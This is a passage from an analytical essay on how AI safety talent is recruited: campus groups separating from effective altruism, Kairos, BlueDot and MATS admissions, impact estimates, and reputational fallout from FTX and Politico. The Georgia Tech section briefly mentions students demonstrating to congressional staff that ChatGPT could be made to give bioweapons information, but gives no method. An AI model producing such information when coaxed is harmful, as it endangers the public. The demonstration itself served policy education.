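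He believed that Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge had seen roughly the same thing, with slightly lower ratios. Graduate students and professors had also engaged much more with AI safety groups, which he attributed to the technical content. Someone at Carnegie Mellon replied that AI safety was popular there too, and that few people went to both groups' events. If that holds elsewhere, AI safety groups are mostly finding new people rather than taking members from EA groups.

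Another reason Jeyapragasan gave was that organizers wanted to spend money on salaries, offices and large venues, which looks strange for a charity club but fairly normal for a technical one.

His figures are very weak evidence of how many applicants end up working on AI safety. Suppose an EA programme gets 20 applicants and an AI safety programme gets 100. If one in ten of the EA applicants and one in fifty of the AI safety applicants end up working on AI safety, each programme has produced two researchers. Nobody has measured these rates, but they could easily differ by that much, because an EA applicant has chosen to think about their career, while an AI safety applicant may just want to learn about deep learning. One commenter similarly said that EA's strength had been how much people gave to it and how long they stayed.

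Organizers at MIT reported much higher dropout than at Harvard in autumn 2022, which they thought might be due to a late start, the lack of an office or a local dislike of reading groups. The application figures are from the same academic year and come from one organizer, who helped to build the group they describe.

Rising public interest in AI makes the comparison harder to interpret. Equal outreach is a fair test of the two names only if both subjects get equal publicity elsewhere, and AI got a great deal in 2022–23. Publicity can change application numbers very quickly. SPAR received 6,000 applications in its latest round in 2026, up from 2,400 six months before, and many applicants mentioned recent events such as the Hugging Face incident. It would therefore be a mistake to credit the whole difference to dropping effective altruism, though the higher number still matters to a student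 deciding which group to run, who can benefit from the publicity either way.

Jeyapragasan raised several of these doubts himself. AI safety groups were new and had a shorter record than EA, and the samples were small. Many of the people he expected to do the most good had joined EA first and switched to AI later, and he thought they would not have joined an AI safety group at the start. Strong ethical commitments might matter more for lasting career changes than he estimated. He also worried that AI safety groups could add to capabilities work, and that mainstream attention would make their outreach less necessary. He was recommending only where additional effort should go, and he wanted EA groups to continue.

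### The case for keeping EA groups

Jessica McCurdy (2023), who was head of groups at the Centre for Effective Altruism, published *Where on the continuum of pure EA to pure AIS should you be?* as a companion to his post during the *EA Strategy Fortnight* (2023), a series of forum posts on the movement's direction. She gave reasons why an organizer who thinks AI may be the biggest problem might still run an EA group, and described herself as fairly confused about the answer to the title's question.

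Her most practical argument was that EA organizers may not be suited to running AI safety groups. Running one well takes technical knowledge, or at least some enthusiasm for acquiring it, and being motivated by EA doesn't make a person excited about machine learning. EA groups also produce AI safety researchers, so an excellent EA group may produce more of them than a mediocre AI safety group would. The EA group's organizer might also meet somebody better suited to starting the AI safety group.

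As evidence that EA groups work, McCurdy noted that almost everyone at a recent summit had been influenced by one. But the summit was for university group organizers and was held just before an EA conference, so people whom EA groups had failed to influence were unlikely to be there. Her doubts about the AI safety success stories were better supported, because the groups in those stories were about a year old, at top universities, run by unusually talented and committed people, and very well funded.

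Some of those worries have faded since. The Harvard and MIT groups have outlasted their first organizers' student years, and *Are we cooked* (edwardf8, 2026) gives a participant's account of the joint workshops they were still running in 2026. Strong groups have also appeared at less famous universities, including Wisconsin–Madison and Boston University. The point about money still stands, at least for the two most cited groups. Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* (2024) records a $1.17 million grant for the operating costs of the Harvard and MIT groups, an unusually large budget for two student clubs. McCurdy's other concern, whether later organizers share the founders' values, is harder to assess.

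She also pointed out that student groups can displace one another. Universities used to have groups for 80,000 Hours and for Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, and EA groups crowded out almost all of them. AI safety groups might do the same to EA groups unless somebody tried to prevent it. Her rough ideal was for the top 5 to 15 universities for AI to have both. The AI safety group would work with academics and train people, while the EA group would be a small place for thinking carefully about which problems matter most. People in AI safety would keep in touch with the EA group in case the answer changed.

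Gledhill (2023), who was on the same organization's groups team, made a related case in *Why EA Community building*. He expected EA groups and AI safety groups to each attract talented people whom the other would miss, and thought that if all the best organizers chose one kind, the other would become irrelevant or die out. He also saw the split as good for AI safety, because the work might go better if people from EA were a large faction but not an overwhelming majority. He thought they trusted one another too readily and were too slow to take outsiders' ideas seriously. He advised EA groups with an AI safety group nearby to put less effort into recruiting the students it would naturally attract, since those students would probably enter the field anyway.

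### Separate support, mostly the same money

Many AI safety groups grew out of EA groups, but by 2024 their organizers wanted some distance from EA. They voted against joint socials with EA groups but were enthusiastic about working with AI ethics clubs, whose members might well disagree with them about extinction. Some organizers worried that EA's reputation would affect their own groups, or that students curious about AI would be put off by EA and EA members by AI. Others thought the two groups motivated each other, especially where they shared organizers. The guide listed the question as uncertain and suggested occasional joint events as a compromise.

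The institutions that supported the groups were separating at about the same time. The Centre for Effective Altruism had been providing AI safety organizers with mentors through a programme it designed for EA groups. In *Strategic Vision for AIS Group Support*, a planning document from December 2023, Agustín Covarrubias proposed building a dedicated service inside the Centre and spinning it off within about six months. AI safety groups needed technical training and very different communication strategies, and the existing programme was still publicly associated mostly with EA. Covarrubias therefore included a separate name and brand in the plan, particularly to help the service reach organizers outside EA.

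The result was Kairos, a non-profit founded in mid-2024. For a year it provided mentoring while Open Philanthropy funded the groups directly. In July 2025 Open Philanthropy closed its university funding programme and handed support for most AI safety groups to Kairos. Open Philanthropy said its view of the groups' value had not changed, and that organizers would benefit from more active support than it could give.

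*Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) describes the new arrangement for supporting campus groups. Accepted organizers receive regular calls with an experienced mentor, access to workshops and written guides, and $500 to get started. They then receive longer-term funding for a budget they draw up with the mentor. Some graduate students can also receive a stipend. Pathfinder accepts only groups focused on AI safety or policy and sends EA groups to the Centre for Effective Altruism, so an organizer who wanted to run both kinds of group would now presumably have to apply to each program separately.

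Kairos has grown quickly. Pathfinder went from 15 organizers a semester to more than 100, and in 2026 Kairos announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) for its next two years.

Separating AI safety groups from effective altruism groups has created at least one new job, finding students to start them. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, a Kairos-funded project launched in 2026, looks for students who could start groups at universities without one. It finds candidates through social media, online communities and referrals, then holds a short call to check their knowledge, initiative, spare time and commitment to the mission. It helps promising founders find co-organizers, plan, build a website and apply to Pathfinder.

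The initiative argues that a founder currently has to be a very unusual student. Someone at a university with no AI safety group must hear about the subject, find out that support exists, and volunteer to become "the AI safety person" on campus. EA groups used to supply some of these people, and McCurdy suggested in 2023 that AI safety groups could keep recruiting organizers from EA groups. Growing the field without EA requires another way to find founders, and a team that looks for them seems a reasonable substitute. It is too early to know whether the groups will last after their founders graduate.

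### A year at Georgia Tech

Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative shows what a group outside Harvard and MIT can do. In *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, Yixiong and Parv describe the group's 2024–25 academic year, when volunteers ran it with support from Open Philanthropy. The group received more than 160 applications for its introductory course and ran 16 cohorts of six to eight people, who met for ninety minutes a week for six weeks. Targeted mailing lists brought in the most people relative to the effort involved.

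Fewer than 20% of the course's 96 to 128 participants became engaged members, or about 25 people at most. But more than 90% of the group's organizers and engaged members had taken the course. The organizers considered the course worthwhile and urged other groups to have something ready for people to do as soon as it ends.

The group's next steps were technical training and research. Eight people joined a study group based on ARENA, an alignment engineering training programme, and most planned to become full-time safety researchers. Research had been harder to offer because no professor at the university was actively interested and outside programmes filled up fast. In April 2025 the group tried using faculty as mentors and its own experienced members as research managers. More than 30 students responded, and six projects ran over the summer.

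The group also did work that was unusual for a student club. Members showed congressional staff in Washington how to get ChatGPT to produce information about biological weapons, which improved the group's credibility on campus. About a dozen members helped answer two federal requests for comment on AI policy, which brought in public policy students and faculty for the first time. Georgia Tech's *Faculty, Students Pilot AI Crisis Simulation* describes an exercise the group designed, in which university researchers played governments and AI companies facing cyberattacks and a possible biological attack. It was one of the few events that attracted senior faculty, though they found some of the premises ridiculous.

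Yixiong and Parv concluded that the group should spend less effort advertising to undergraduates. They feared that some of the dangers would arrive soon, and a good first-year student needs at least two years to become employable, while a graduate student may only need to change research topic. An organizer at the University of Chicago disagreed. Chicago's group gives beginners their first research experience, which he thought could help them get a job about a year sooner, even if the whole path still takes three years or more. He admitted that he expected AI to develop more slowly than most organizers do. He also argued that the students who took short timelines most seriously tended to drop out, as three had at Chicago, so it made sense to plan for a longer future with those who stayed.

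### Where members end up

The latest counts of groups don't cover the whole world. In autumn 2025, Kairos counted Pathfinder organizers at 51 universities in 11 countries, which leaves out groups it doesn't support. In 2026, the AI Safety Seeding Initiative found groups at 37 of the top 100 universities in the United States. Its priorities for new groups included Duke, Johns Hopkins and New York University, so some prominent universities still lack standalone groups.

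There is much less data on members' careers. The Seeding Initiative cites Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey, which didn't separate AI safety groups from EA groups. Khire, yix and colleagues have since reported, in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*, that more than 15 members found roles in AI safety that year. They call this result an outlier and credit the improvement partly to spotting promising people during the course and giving them much more of the organizers' time.

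Kairos identified around 80 people who went on to full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations after taking part in its programmes. It used an AI agent to search for past participants, then checked each case by hand, and it regards the total as conservative. The figure includes people from SPAR and other programmes, so we can't tell how many came from campus groups. Kairos also says that its most promising participants now start having an impact within five to nine months, rather than the one to three years it used to expect. Some did so by leaving university or a well-paid job. This is encouraging, but it describes the best recruits and doesn't contradict the Chicago organizer's figure of three years for a typical beginner.

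Some of the people in these totals would have entered the field anyway, so none of the totals measures a counterfactual effect. The nearest estimate of one is for an open online course. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* found 123 graduates working more or less full time on AI safety, 18 of whom had been doing so before the course, and estimated that 20 would not have been in the field without it. At the same ratio, two or three of Georgia Tech's 15 placements would be people who entered the field because of the group. The true number could well be higher, because a campus group meets students before most of them have chosen a career.

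## How courses and research fellowships select and place people

Newcomers usually take an online course or apply for a research fellowship, either after joining a campus group or instead of joining one. A fellowship is a paid, time-limited programme of supervised AI safety research. The courses take thousands of people a year. The fellowships reject nearly everyone who applies, so their admissions criteria strongly affect who ends up in the field.

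### BlueDot, from reading groups to recruiting

BlueDot Impact, which runs the best-known courses, came out of effective altruism. In 2021 its founders ran AI safety reading groups with the EA group in Cambridge, which grew into a course called AGI Safety Fundamentals. The same team ran a course on alternative proteins, which interest people in EA mainly because of farm animals. The team set up BlueDot Impact as a separate organization in 2022 so that it could concentrate on courses, as BlueDot explained at its launch.

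At first BlueDot still recruited partly from people who were running groups. BlueDot Impact's *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals*, the call for the round that began in February 2023, listed "community builders" among the people BlueDot wanted. The course later became AI Safety Fundamentals, and BlueDot Impact's *5-day Intro to Transformative AI Course* offered a quick grounding in how AI affects society. BlueDot no longer teaches its proteins course. It now teaches AGI strategy, AI governance, technical AI safety and biosecurity, and a longtermist would probably have chosen the same four subjects. According to BlueDot Impact's *About this blog*, its mission is to "build the workforce that protects humanity", which may or may not include people not yet born.

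BlueDot Impact had 400 participants in 2022 and 3,500 in 2024, and says more than 10,000 people have now taken its courses. BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety* lists the people it wants for its most technical course: researchers in machine learning or a nearby field, engineers from industry, and people at or just out of a top university who have good options. Applicants need to know roughly how language models work, which they can learn from a two-hour online course. BlueDot assumes they already think AI safety matters, but it doesn't mention moral views or assume any particular reason for thinking so.

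The course takes 30 hours, spread over six days or six weeks. For each session, participants read and write for two to three hours, then discuss the material for two hours with an expert in a group of about eight. BlueDot calls this "a talent pipeline, not just a course". Its staff look for promising participants during the course, introduce them to hiring managers and fellowship staff, and give some of them small grants. Graduates can also apply for a follow-on project with an expert, which many show employers as their first piece of safety research.

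### How MATS chooses

MATS began as a part-time project run by Stanford students and now places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. In May 2026 MATS (2026) produced an unsigned set of 31 analyses of its own admissions, to help plan the autumn intake. They give an unusually detailed picture of how a fellowship picks people. The numbers for summer 2026 come from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*

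| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got a work test or similar from a mentor | 519 | 23.6% |
| Made at least one mentor's ranking | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

Applicants first fill out a form about their background, experience and motivation, which MATS said would take most people one or two hours. A language model removes applicants who clearly fall short. Language models then score the rest, and this second stage eliminates more people than any other. In the largest track, which covers experimental research, half the score is for research skill, 35% for technical execution and 15% for soft skills.

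MATS also reduces the research mark of applicants whose experience is far from what the mentors work on. Suppose two applicants would each score 80 out of 100 on everything, but only one has done directly relevant research. That applicant's total stays at 80, while MATS multiplies the other's research mark by 0.6, which lowers their total to 64. A good physicist with no AI research is therefore at a considerable disadvantage, whatever their reason for being interested in AI safety.

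At MATS, advisers pick the mentors and the mentors make the final choice of fellows, a system MATS calls a "chain of trust". The mentors are volunteers. Ryan Kidd, MATS's director, describes them as its main client and says MATS can't make them take people they don't want. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, which describes a 31-hour application to an earlier cohort, reports that mentors mostly wanted to hear about two research projects close to their own interests and asked little about software engineering or more conceptual work.

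MATS's summer 2026 form asked applicants to put a list of AI risks in order, and MATS scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how well it matched a reference order. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, also unsigned, presents this as one of three ways to tell whether people are working on AI safety "for the right reasons". Mentors ranked 3.8% of the lowest-scoring fifth of applicants and 15.1% of the highest-scoring fifth. MATS's account of the form mentions nothing about ethics or future generations.

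The risk question looks like a test of belief, but it may mostly test how much people have read. Many low scorers dropped out before a mentor saw them, even though the published scoring formula for the largest track doesn't include the question. Someone who has followed AI safety for years probably knows the expected order and also has better research to show. Among applicants to that track who reached the mentors, the score was less informative. A randomly chosen applicant whom a mentor ranked would have a higher score than one whom no mentor ranked about 61% of the time, while chance would give 50%. The number of AI safety courses and other activities an applicant had taken part in predicted almost nothing.

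Someone who cares only about people alive today could presumably do as well on the question as a longtermist, since both have reason to rank a catastrophe that kills everyone among their top concerns. Fellows are still assessed on commitment after admission. According to MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, mentors rate them on "mission alignment" along with skill, execution and knowledge. These four ratings are so closely correlated that a high mission alignment rating may mainly mean that the mentor liked the fellow's work.

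MATS reports that applications predict those ratings poorly. In the three cohorts it could check, everything it knew about applicants explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation. A timed programming test predicted who got in but not how well they did afterwards. MATS thinks that it can identify applicants who are unlikely to succeed, but that ranking the strongest ones is largely guesswork.

### From the research phase to a job

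The MATS research phase lasted ten weeks in 2024. Writing for MATS that year, yams, Jones and colleagues thought this was too short to train even a fast learner from scratch, and preferred applicants who were already "90 percent of the way there". MATS had also stopped requiring fellows to attend seminars and work through the AI Safety Fundamentals reading. Fellows valued these less when they were compulsory than later cohorts did when attendance was optional. Attendance at the optional sessions still dwindled as research took up more of the fellows' time. A fellow can therefore spend the whole programme on one technical problem, without much discussion of which problems matter most.

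Fellows who continue into the extension work more independently and see their mentors less. In its report on the spring 2024 extension, MATS said this had made research managers, who help fellows plan and get unstuck, more useful. Most fellows in that extension were aiming for a job at a frontier lab, one of the companies that build the most advanced models, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to get such a job and succeeded.

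MATS now says that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety and 10% founded an organization in the field. These figures don't show how many of the rest went into capabilities work. In a 2025 survey by MATS, 32 alumni credited the programme with improving their skills and almost as many, 30, with strengthening their résumé, while 24 credited it with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. Only 123 people answered, and MATS warns that they were probably the more successful ones.

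People used to recommend SPAR's part-time projects to applicants whom the paid fellowships had rejected, but after its recent surge in applications, SPAR is hardly a safe fallback. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, runs Astra, a fully funded, in-person fellowship that includes a track for people who want to do fieldbuilding. The Anthropic Fellows Program pays for research on alignment and safety. *Programs Directory*, compiled by a former fellow, says successful applicants need a solid piece of technical work and a specific reason for being drawn to the research area. That reason could be either a fear of extinction or a fascination with how models work.

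### How many careers can BlueDot claim?

80,000 Hours says BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people, of whom nearly 1,000 now have full-time AI safety roles. It argues that if the courses made each of these nearly 1,000 people about 10% more likely to join the field, that is like being directly responsible for nearly 100 careers. The 10% is a guess, and the estimate depends almost entirely on it.

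The sum also needs a small correction. Suppose a course raises people's chances of joining the field by 10%, from 20% to 22%. Out of every 22 people who join, 20 would have joined anyway, so the course accounts for 2 in 22, or about 91 in 1,000. The correction is much larger if the course has a larger effect.

| How much likelier the course made each person to join | Careers by simple multiplication | Careers after the correction |
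|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 10 |
| 5% | 50 | 48 |
| 10% | 100 | 91 |
| 25% | 250 | 200 |
| 50% | 500 | 333 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 500 |

BlueDot estimates that about 16% of the 2022 graduates working in the field would not have been there without its course. The same share of 1,000 would be about 160 careers, so 80,000 Hours' figure may be slightly low. However, the course may have mattered more in 2022, when there were fewer other ways to learn about AI safety. Jamie Bernardi, who used to run the course, wrote in 2024 that people take it because they are already interested, so you never find out what they would have done without it.

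80,000 Hours says BlueDot has a team of seven and thinks each member has probably contributed more than they would have in a direct role. At 10%, each team member accounts for 13 careers, which would be hard to match in a direct role. At 1%, the figure is between one and two, and they might have done as well by taking safety jobs themselves. Both figures exclude the people who lead the discussion groups.

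The figure of 1,000 is doubtful. The same article's count of the whole field for 2025 is only a little higher, so if both counts measured the same thing, almost everyone in the field would be a BlueDot graduate. The counts probably measure different things. The field has also grown since 2025, and that count was probably low. Some graduates were already working on AI safety when they took the course. BlueDot Impact also includes governance and biosecurity students in its 7,000, and some of their jobs may appear in one count but not the other. BlueDot itself says, more vaguely, that "100s" of its graduates are now working on making AI go well.

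### The missing comparison group

BlueDot also says that 25% of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months. A quarter of 7,000 is 1,750, well above the 1,000 that 80,000 Hours counts, so BlueDot must be using a broader definition, which it doesn't give. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters (2026), an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, found similar gaps in the published results of 17 programmes, including BlueDot, MATS, SPAR, Astra and the Anthropic fellowship. None had compared its participants with similar people who didn't take part, and only two published the response rate for the survey behind their claims.

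She considers MATS one of the most transparent. In its alumni survey, 78% said their publications "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. But 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend, and Thomas-Walters suspects that people this keen would mostly have got into AI safety anyway. A fellowship can have a high placement rate because it picks people who would have succeeded without it. Being more selective would raise that rate but might reduce the fellowship's counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what participants do and what they would have done without it.

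Weronika Żurek, who took Astra's fieldbuilding track, writes in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) that a fellowship admitting people who are less committed to the mission may see more of them leave, but has more scope to change what they do with their lives. A funder who rewards placement rates will therefore tend to favour programmes that recruit people who are already convinced.

Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out. Programmes already have the application scores, and public profiles could show who was working on AI safety 18 months later. MATS looks like a good candidate, since it waitlisted 63 people in summer 2026 and admits that it can't reliably rank its best applicants. Its cohorts are small, though, so she would like several programmes to pool their data.

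Kidd responded to the wider criticism that MATS mainly tries to get people into safety careers faster, so asking whether they would have been hired eventually misses much of the benefit. In the alumni survey, 10% said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% by one to six months. When someone else suggested admitting people by lottery for one round, Kidd replied that AGI might be only a few years away and that weaker fellows would waste scarce mentors' time. That is a serious objection to a lottery, but as Thomas-Walters pointed out, it doesn't apply to looking up what happened to past applicants.

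Someone who selects participants for ML4Good, which runs short AI safety training programmes, had a better objection to Thomas-Walters's design: the programme exists mostly for the three best people in a cohort of fifteen, and comparing the fifteenth-ranked applicant with the sixteenth reveals little about its effect on them. Thomas-Walters answered that the best people are also the most likely to have found a job without the programme. Both could be right. Comparing applicants near the cutoff would help MATS decide whether to admit another twenty fellows, but would be much less useful for judging whether MATS should exist.

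It would also leave out who the employer would have hired instead. If a fellow takes a job that someone equally good would otherwise have filled, the programme has changed who works in AI safety but hasn't added anyone. None of the 17 programmes had published anything on this.

### Two thousand researchers and three hundred others

Kairos and Constellation estimate that about 2,000 people will train as AI safety research fellows in 2026, and only about 300 in fellowships for other kinds of work. Żurek's estimate for research is similar, at 2,000 to 2,500, but she guesses that governance fellowships alone produce several hundred people a year, so the figure of 300 may be too low. Some people do more than one fellowship, but even with a generous allowance for that, programmes are training more researchers this year than 80,000 Hours counted in the whole field in 2025.

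Clay (2025) argued in *AI Safety's Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for Researchers* that this was the wrong mix. Clay had finished a selective fellowship for school-age students, then spent six months applying for others without success. He counted more than 20 full-time fellowships, only three of them for people who didn't want to do research, and none of those three accepted more than 2% of applicants. Leaders of safety organizations broadly agreed that the field's greatest shortage wasn't of researchers. In one survey, 25 leaders in EA most wanted people with skills in leadership, policy and dealing with the media.

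He argues that selecting for research ability excludes people who would be good at other work. Someone better at research than 94% of people may fail to get a fellowship, even though they might have been better than 99% at government work. Those who get in can later show employers that they care about AI safety, which gives them an advantage even for jobs that involve no research. Students see which programmes exist and conclude that research is the way into the field.

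Clay illustrated this with two candidates for a senior management job, a researcher who had been through MATS and a professional manager with an MBA who discovered AI safety in mid-career. He thought many employers would see the researcher as more committed, even if the manager had put in a lot of unpaid effort. A commenter with a lot of hiring experience said he would also choose the researcher, but his reason was that he could teach a researcher to manage people and couldn't teach a manager enough of the technical side to set priorities. That is a good reason when hiring managers for technical teams, but it doesn't explain why a future lobbyist or press officer should have to complete a research fellowship first.

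The imbalance also affects the fellowships' own hiring. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, received thousands of applications for one round of its policy fellowship. It was also hiring someone to help run the fellowship, and only a few qualified people applied. Programmes have begun to respond. Astra has a fieldbuilding track, and MATS now lists BlueDot's chief executive, Dewi Erwan, as a mentor whose focus is attracting people to the field.

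### What employers say they lack

In late 2025 John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS. Their main complaint was a shortage of senior people who can supervise others. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before quality suffers, so organizations with money to hire often look for someone who needs almost no supervision. The 2,000 fellows therefore seem less likely to solve the field's shortage of people. If supervision limits the number of junior jobs, many fellows are competing for the same ones, and placing one may often mean that another misses out. Fellows can become supervisors, but that takes years.

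Employers also wanted "research taste", the ability to pick a promising question and drop a bad one without being told. Many expected it to matter more as AI takes over routine work. Senior engineers got more out of AI coding tools because they noticed badly designed code that juniors often accepted. In MATS's 2024 interviews, most organizations wanted people who could quickly run experiments on existing ideas, and few wanted another person with big ideas of their own. They still preferred the fast experimenters in 2025, but most technical organizations expected people who can open up new lines of research to become more valuable within two years. MATS hasn't formally checked how its 2024 findings held up, so it is hard to know how much to trust the new forecast.

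Candidates for policy jobs mainly lacked experience of government. Many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies exist or how Congress differs from the executive branch, and employers thought much of this could only be learned by working in government. Teichman did fewer interviews on policy, but a former civil servant with no connection to EA would seem to have an advantage.

Employers placed the most trust in having worked with a candidate, or in a strong recommendation from a colleague they knew. When most of the field had come through EA, friends from the movement could often provide that recommendation. A fellowship can provide one for someone without such friends, which may be a large part of its value to recruits from outside EA, provided they can get in. To make this easier, some of Teichman's interviewees wanted a standard written evaluation from each fellow's mentor.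 Others suggested four-week work trials, which would produce less research than a fellowship but let employers see four or five times as many people.

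## What separation from effective altruism does for reputation

A scandal at one organization can hurt others through a shared name, shared funders or shared staff. If the treasurer of a charity's Leeds branch steals from it, donors may stop giving to the Bristol branch too, because the name is all they know about either. When a shared funder collapses, its grantees lose their funding even if nobody thinks any less of them. Staff take their associations to new jobs, where a journalist or a rival can bring them up. An AI safety group that leaves effective altruism off its posters avoids the shared name, but it may still share a funder and some organizers with the EA group on its campus.

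### What happened at FTX

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, publicly promoted EA and said he was making money to give it away. In November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw their deposits and FTX could not pay them, because billions of dollars had gone to Bankman-Fried's own trading firm. FTX went bankrupt on 11 November, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

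AnonymousEAForumAccount (2023) recalled in *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* that people in EA had expected the FTX Foundation to be one of the movement's biggest funders. Its Future Fund, which William MacAskill advised, paid for AI safety and other work on the long-run future. In Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey of career influences, 7 of the 329 respondents listed FTX's charitable arm and 6 listed MATS. FTX had also invested about $500 million in Anthropic.

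When FTX collapsed, its grants stopped at once. PYMNTS's *FTX Collapse Robs Researchers of Funding* (2023) included university researchers among those harmed. Dropping the effective altruism name would not have protected them, because researchers lost their grants whether or not they were involved in the movement.

### What people thought afterwards

Most of the evidence on EA's reputation comes from Rethink Priorities, whose main surveys are below.

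| When | Who answered | Number | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2022 – Feb 2023 | Students who had come across EA | 233 | 13 mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried |
| Dec 2022 | EA community | 1,312 | Satisfaction fell by about half a point out of 10 |
| Jul – Sep 2024 | American adults | 4,890 | 1–2% had really heard of EA |
| Feb – Apr 2025 | American adults | About 5,600 | 1–2% had really heard of EA, and most of them liked it |

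The FTX collapse damaged trust in effective altruism most among people inside the movement. In a December 2022 survey that Rethink Priorities ran with the Centre for Effective Altruism, 31% of respondents said they had lost substantial trust in EA's leaders or public figures. Most had new concerns about its central organizations and its norms, but only 25% had new concerns about its principles. The survey missed anyone who had already left. *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 2024) reports that satisfaction was slightly lower a year later, at 6.77 out of 10 compared with 6.99 just after the collapse.

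The most important result for recruitment is that 38% said they were less likely to associate themselves with EA publicly. A member who keeps the same beliefs and job but stops using the name has, in a sense, already separated. Some people may therefore be moving to standalone groups to avoid an embarrassing label, whatever strategic reasons they give.

Behaviour also changed. AnonymousEAForumAccount collected public data on EA and found that the trend in most measures broke at about the time FTX failed. The EA newsletter went from gaining 289 subscribers a month to losing 153, and new Giving What We Can pledges fell by about 70%. A student who looked up EA was also more likely to find something unpleasant. In early 2022, one of the 19 related searches that Google listed for effective altruism was clearly negative. By the summer of 2023, 8 of 19 were, including "effective altruism cult".

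The author cautioned that these figures don't show what caused the decline, which probably came partly from disillusionment and partly from having less money for outreach. But two details suggest that a separate name helped. 80,000 Hours, which doesn't have EA in its name, later released figures that showed no large effect. And Ben West, then the Centre for Effective Altruism's interim managing director, reported in *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* (June 2023) that fundraising for particular causes had hardly suffered, while fundraising to build the EA community had suffered mildly or moderately. West's report was his best guess from talking to fundraisers, and interest in AI was rising so fast that 80,000 Hours might have grown under almost any circumstances.

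### The public mostly missed it

West concluded that FTX had not changed attitudes to EA much overall, largely because so few people knew what EA was. Surveys can easily overstate how many do. YouGov reported in 2023 that 22% of Americans were familiar with effective altruism. Rethink Priorities replied in *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* (2023) that about 16% would claim to have heard of it, but that only 1–3% actually had when their claims were checked. In a later survey, 8% of people claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which Rethink had made up.

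In the second wave of its Pulse survey, Rethink Priorities found that 65–70% of Americans who knew about EA in 2025 viewed it positively and 20–28% viewed it negatively. Those who had also heard of FTX rated EA 4.5 on average, against 5.5 for those who had not. The scandal may have caused this difference, or people who follow the news closely may have read other criticism of EA. Only 1–2% of the 5,600 respondents knew about EA, so Rethink was comparing groups of a few dozen.

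In his 2023 case for AI safety groups, Kuhan Jeyapragasan took comfort from a Rethink survey in which, he said, only 20% of people who had heard of EA had heard of FTX. Support for that figure is hard to find in Rethink's published results. The figures West compiled count people who mentioned FTX when asked about EA, which was 5.6% of the students who had encountered EA and about 1% of the public who had, but people can know about FTX without mentioning it. The 20% looks more like the share of all American adults who say they have heard of FTX, which was 19% in 2024 and 16% in 2025. People who know about EA are disproportionately young, well-paid, highly educated and male, and presumably more likely than average to have heard of a bankrupt crypto exchange, so the true figure for them is probably well above 20%.

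His broader impression, that the scandal had done less harm among top students than he first expected, is better supported. In May 2023, the Centre for Effective Altruism asked university organizers how worried they were about their group's image on campus, and their average answer was 3.8 out of 10. Only two mentioned FTX, and both said they had seen no effect from it.

Rethink Priorities suggested in its report on the first wave of its Pulse survey that more than 10% of students at elite American universities may have heard of effective altruism (EA). If 10% have, and they dislike it as often as other Americans who know about it, then only roughly 2–3% of the students on such a campus start out with a bad opinion of it. That is far too few to explain why MIT's AI safety programmes got five times as many applications as its EA programmes. Most of that gap must come from students wanting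 to learn about AI or not knowing what effective altruism means.

None of these surveys covered machine-learning researchers, journalists or government officials, who matter more to AI safety than the average adult and are more likely to know about both EA and FTX. A commenter asked West whether anyone planned to survey the technology industry and leading academics, and he said he knew of no plans.

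### Politico and the fellows

In a June 2023 post, the Centre for Effective Altruism's head of communications suspected that FTX had damaged EA's standing with journalists and politicians, judged the EA brand "neutral-to-harmful" for AI safety, and proposed building a coalition that didn't use it. This seemed urgent because the next six months looked especially important for influencing policy.

Four months later, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Politico alleged that the network was pushing policymakers to make preventing an AI apocalypse their top priority, potentially neglecting other worries and benefiting leading AI companies tied to the network. The researcher Deborah Raji argued that a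 licensing system for AI, which she said Open Philanthropy was promoting, would entrench a few large firms. In Fortune, Lazzaro (2023) summarized the report as showing influence wielded "covertly".

Politico noted that the payments were legal. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which ran the fellowship, had received $2.9 million in seed funding from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that Horizon was a separate organization. He said its founders had started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy until they could set up their own legal entity, and he denied that Open Philanthropy had a say in screening, training or placing fellows. Even The New American's hostile article, *Big Money AI Tech Network Has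 Tentacles Throughout Washington*, included his denial.

Levine's reply addresses whether Open Philanthropy gave orders, but not whether a programme might select people who already agree with its funder and so need no orders. Still, agreeing with EA about a policy is weak evidence of having got the idea from EA. The Examiner noted that national security hawks also tend to favour export controls on advanced chips, for reasons to do with China.

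Horizon did not have effective altruism in its name, and this gave it very little protection. A reporter could follow the money.

### The appointment of Paul Christiano

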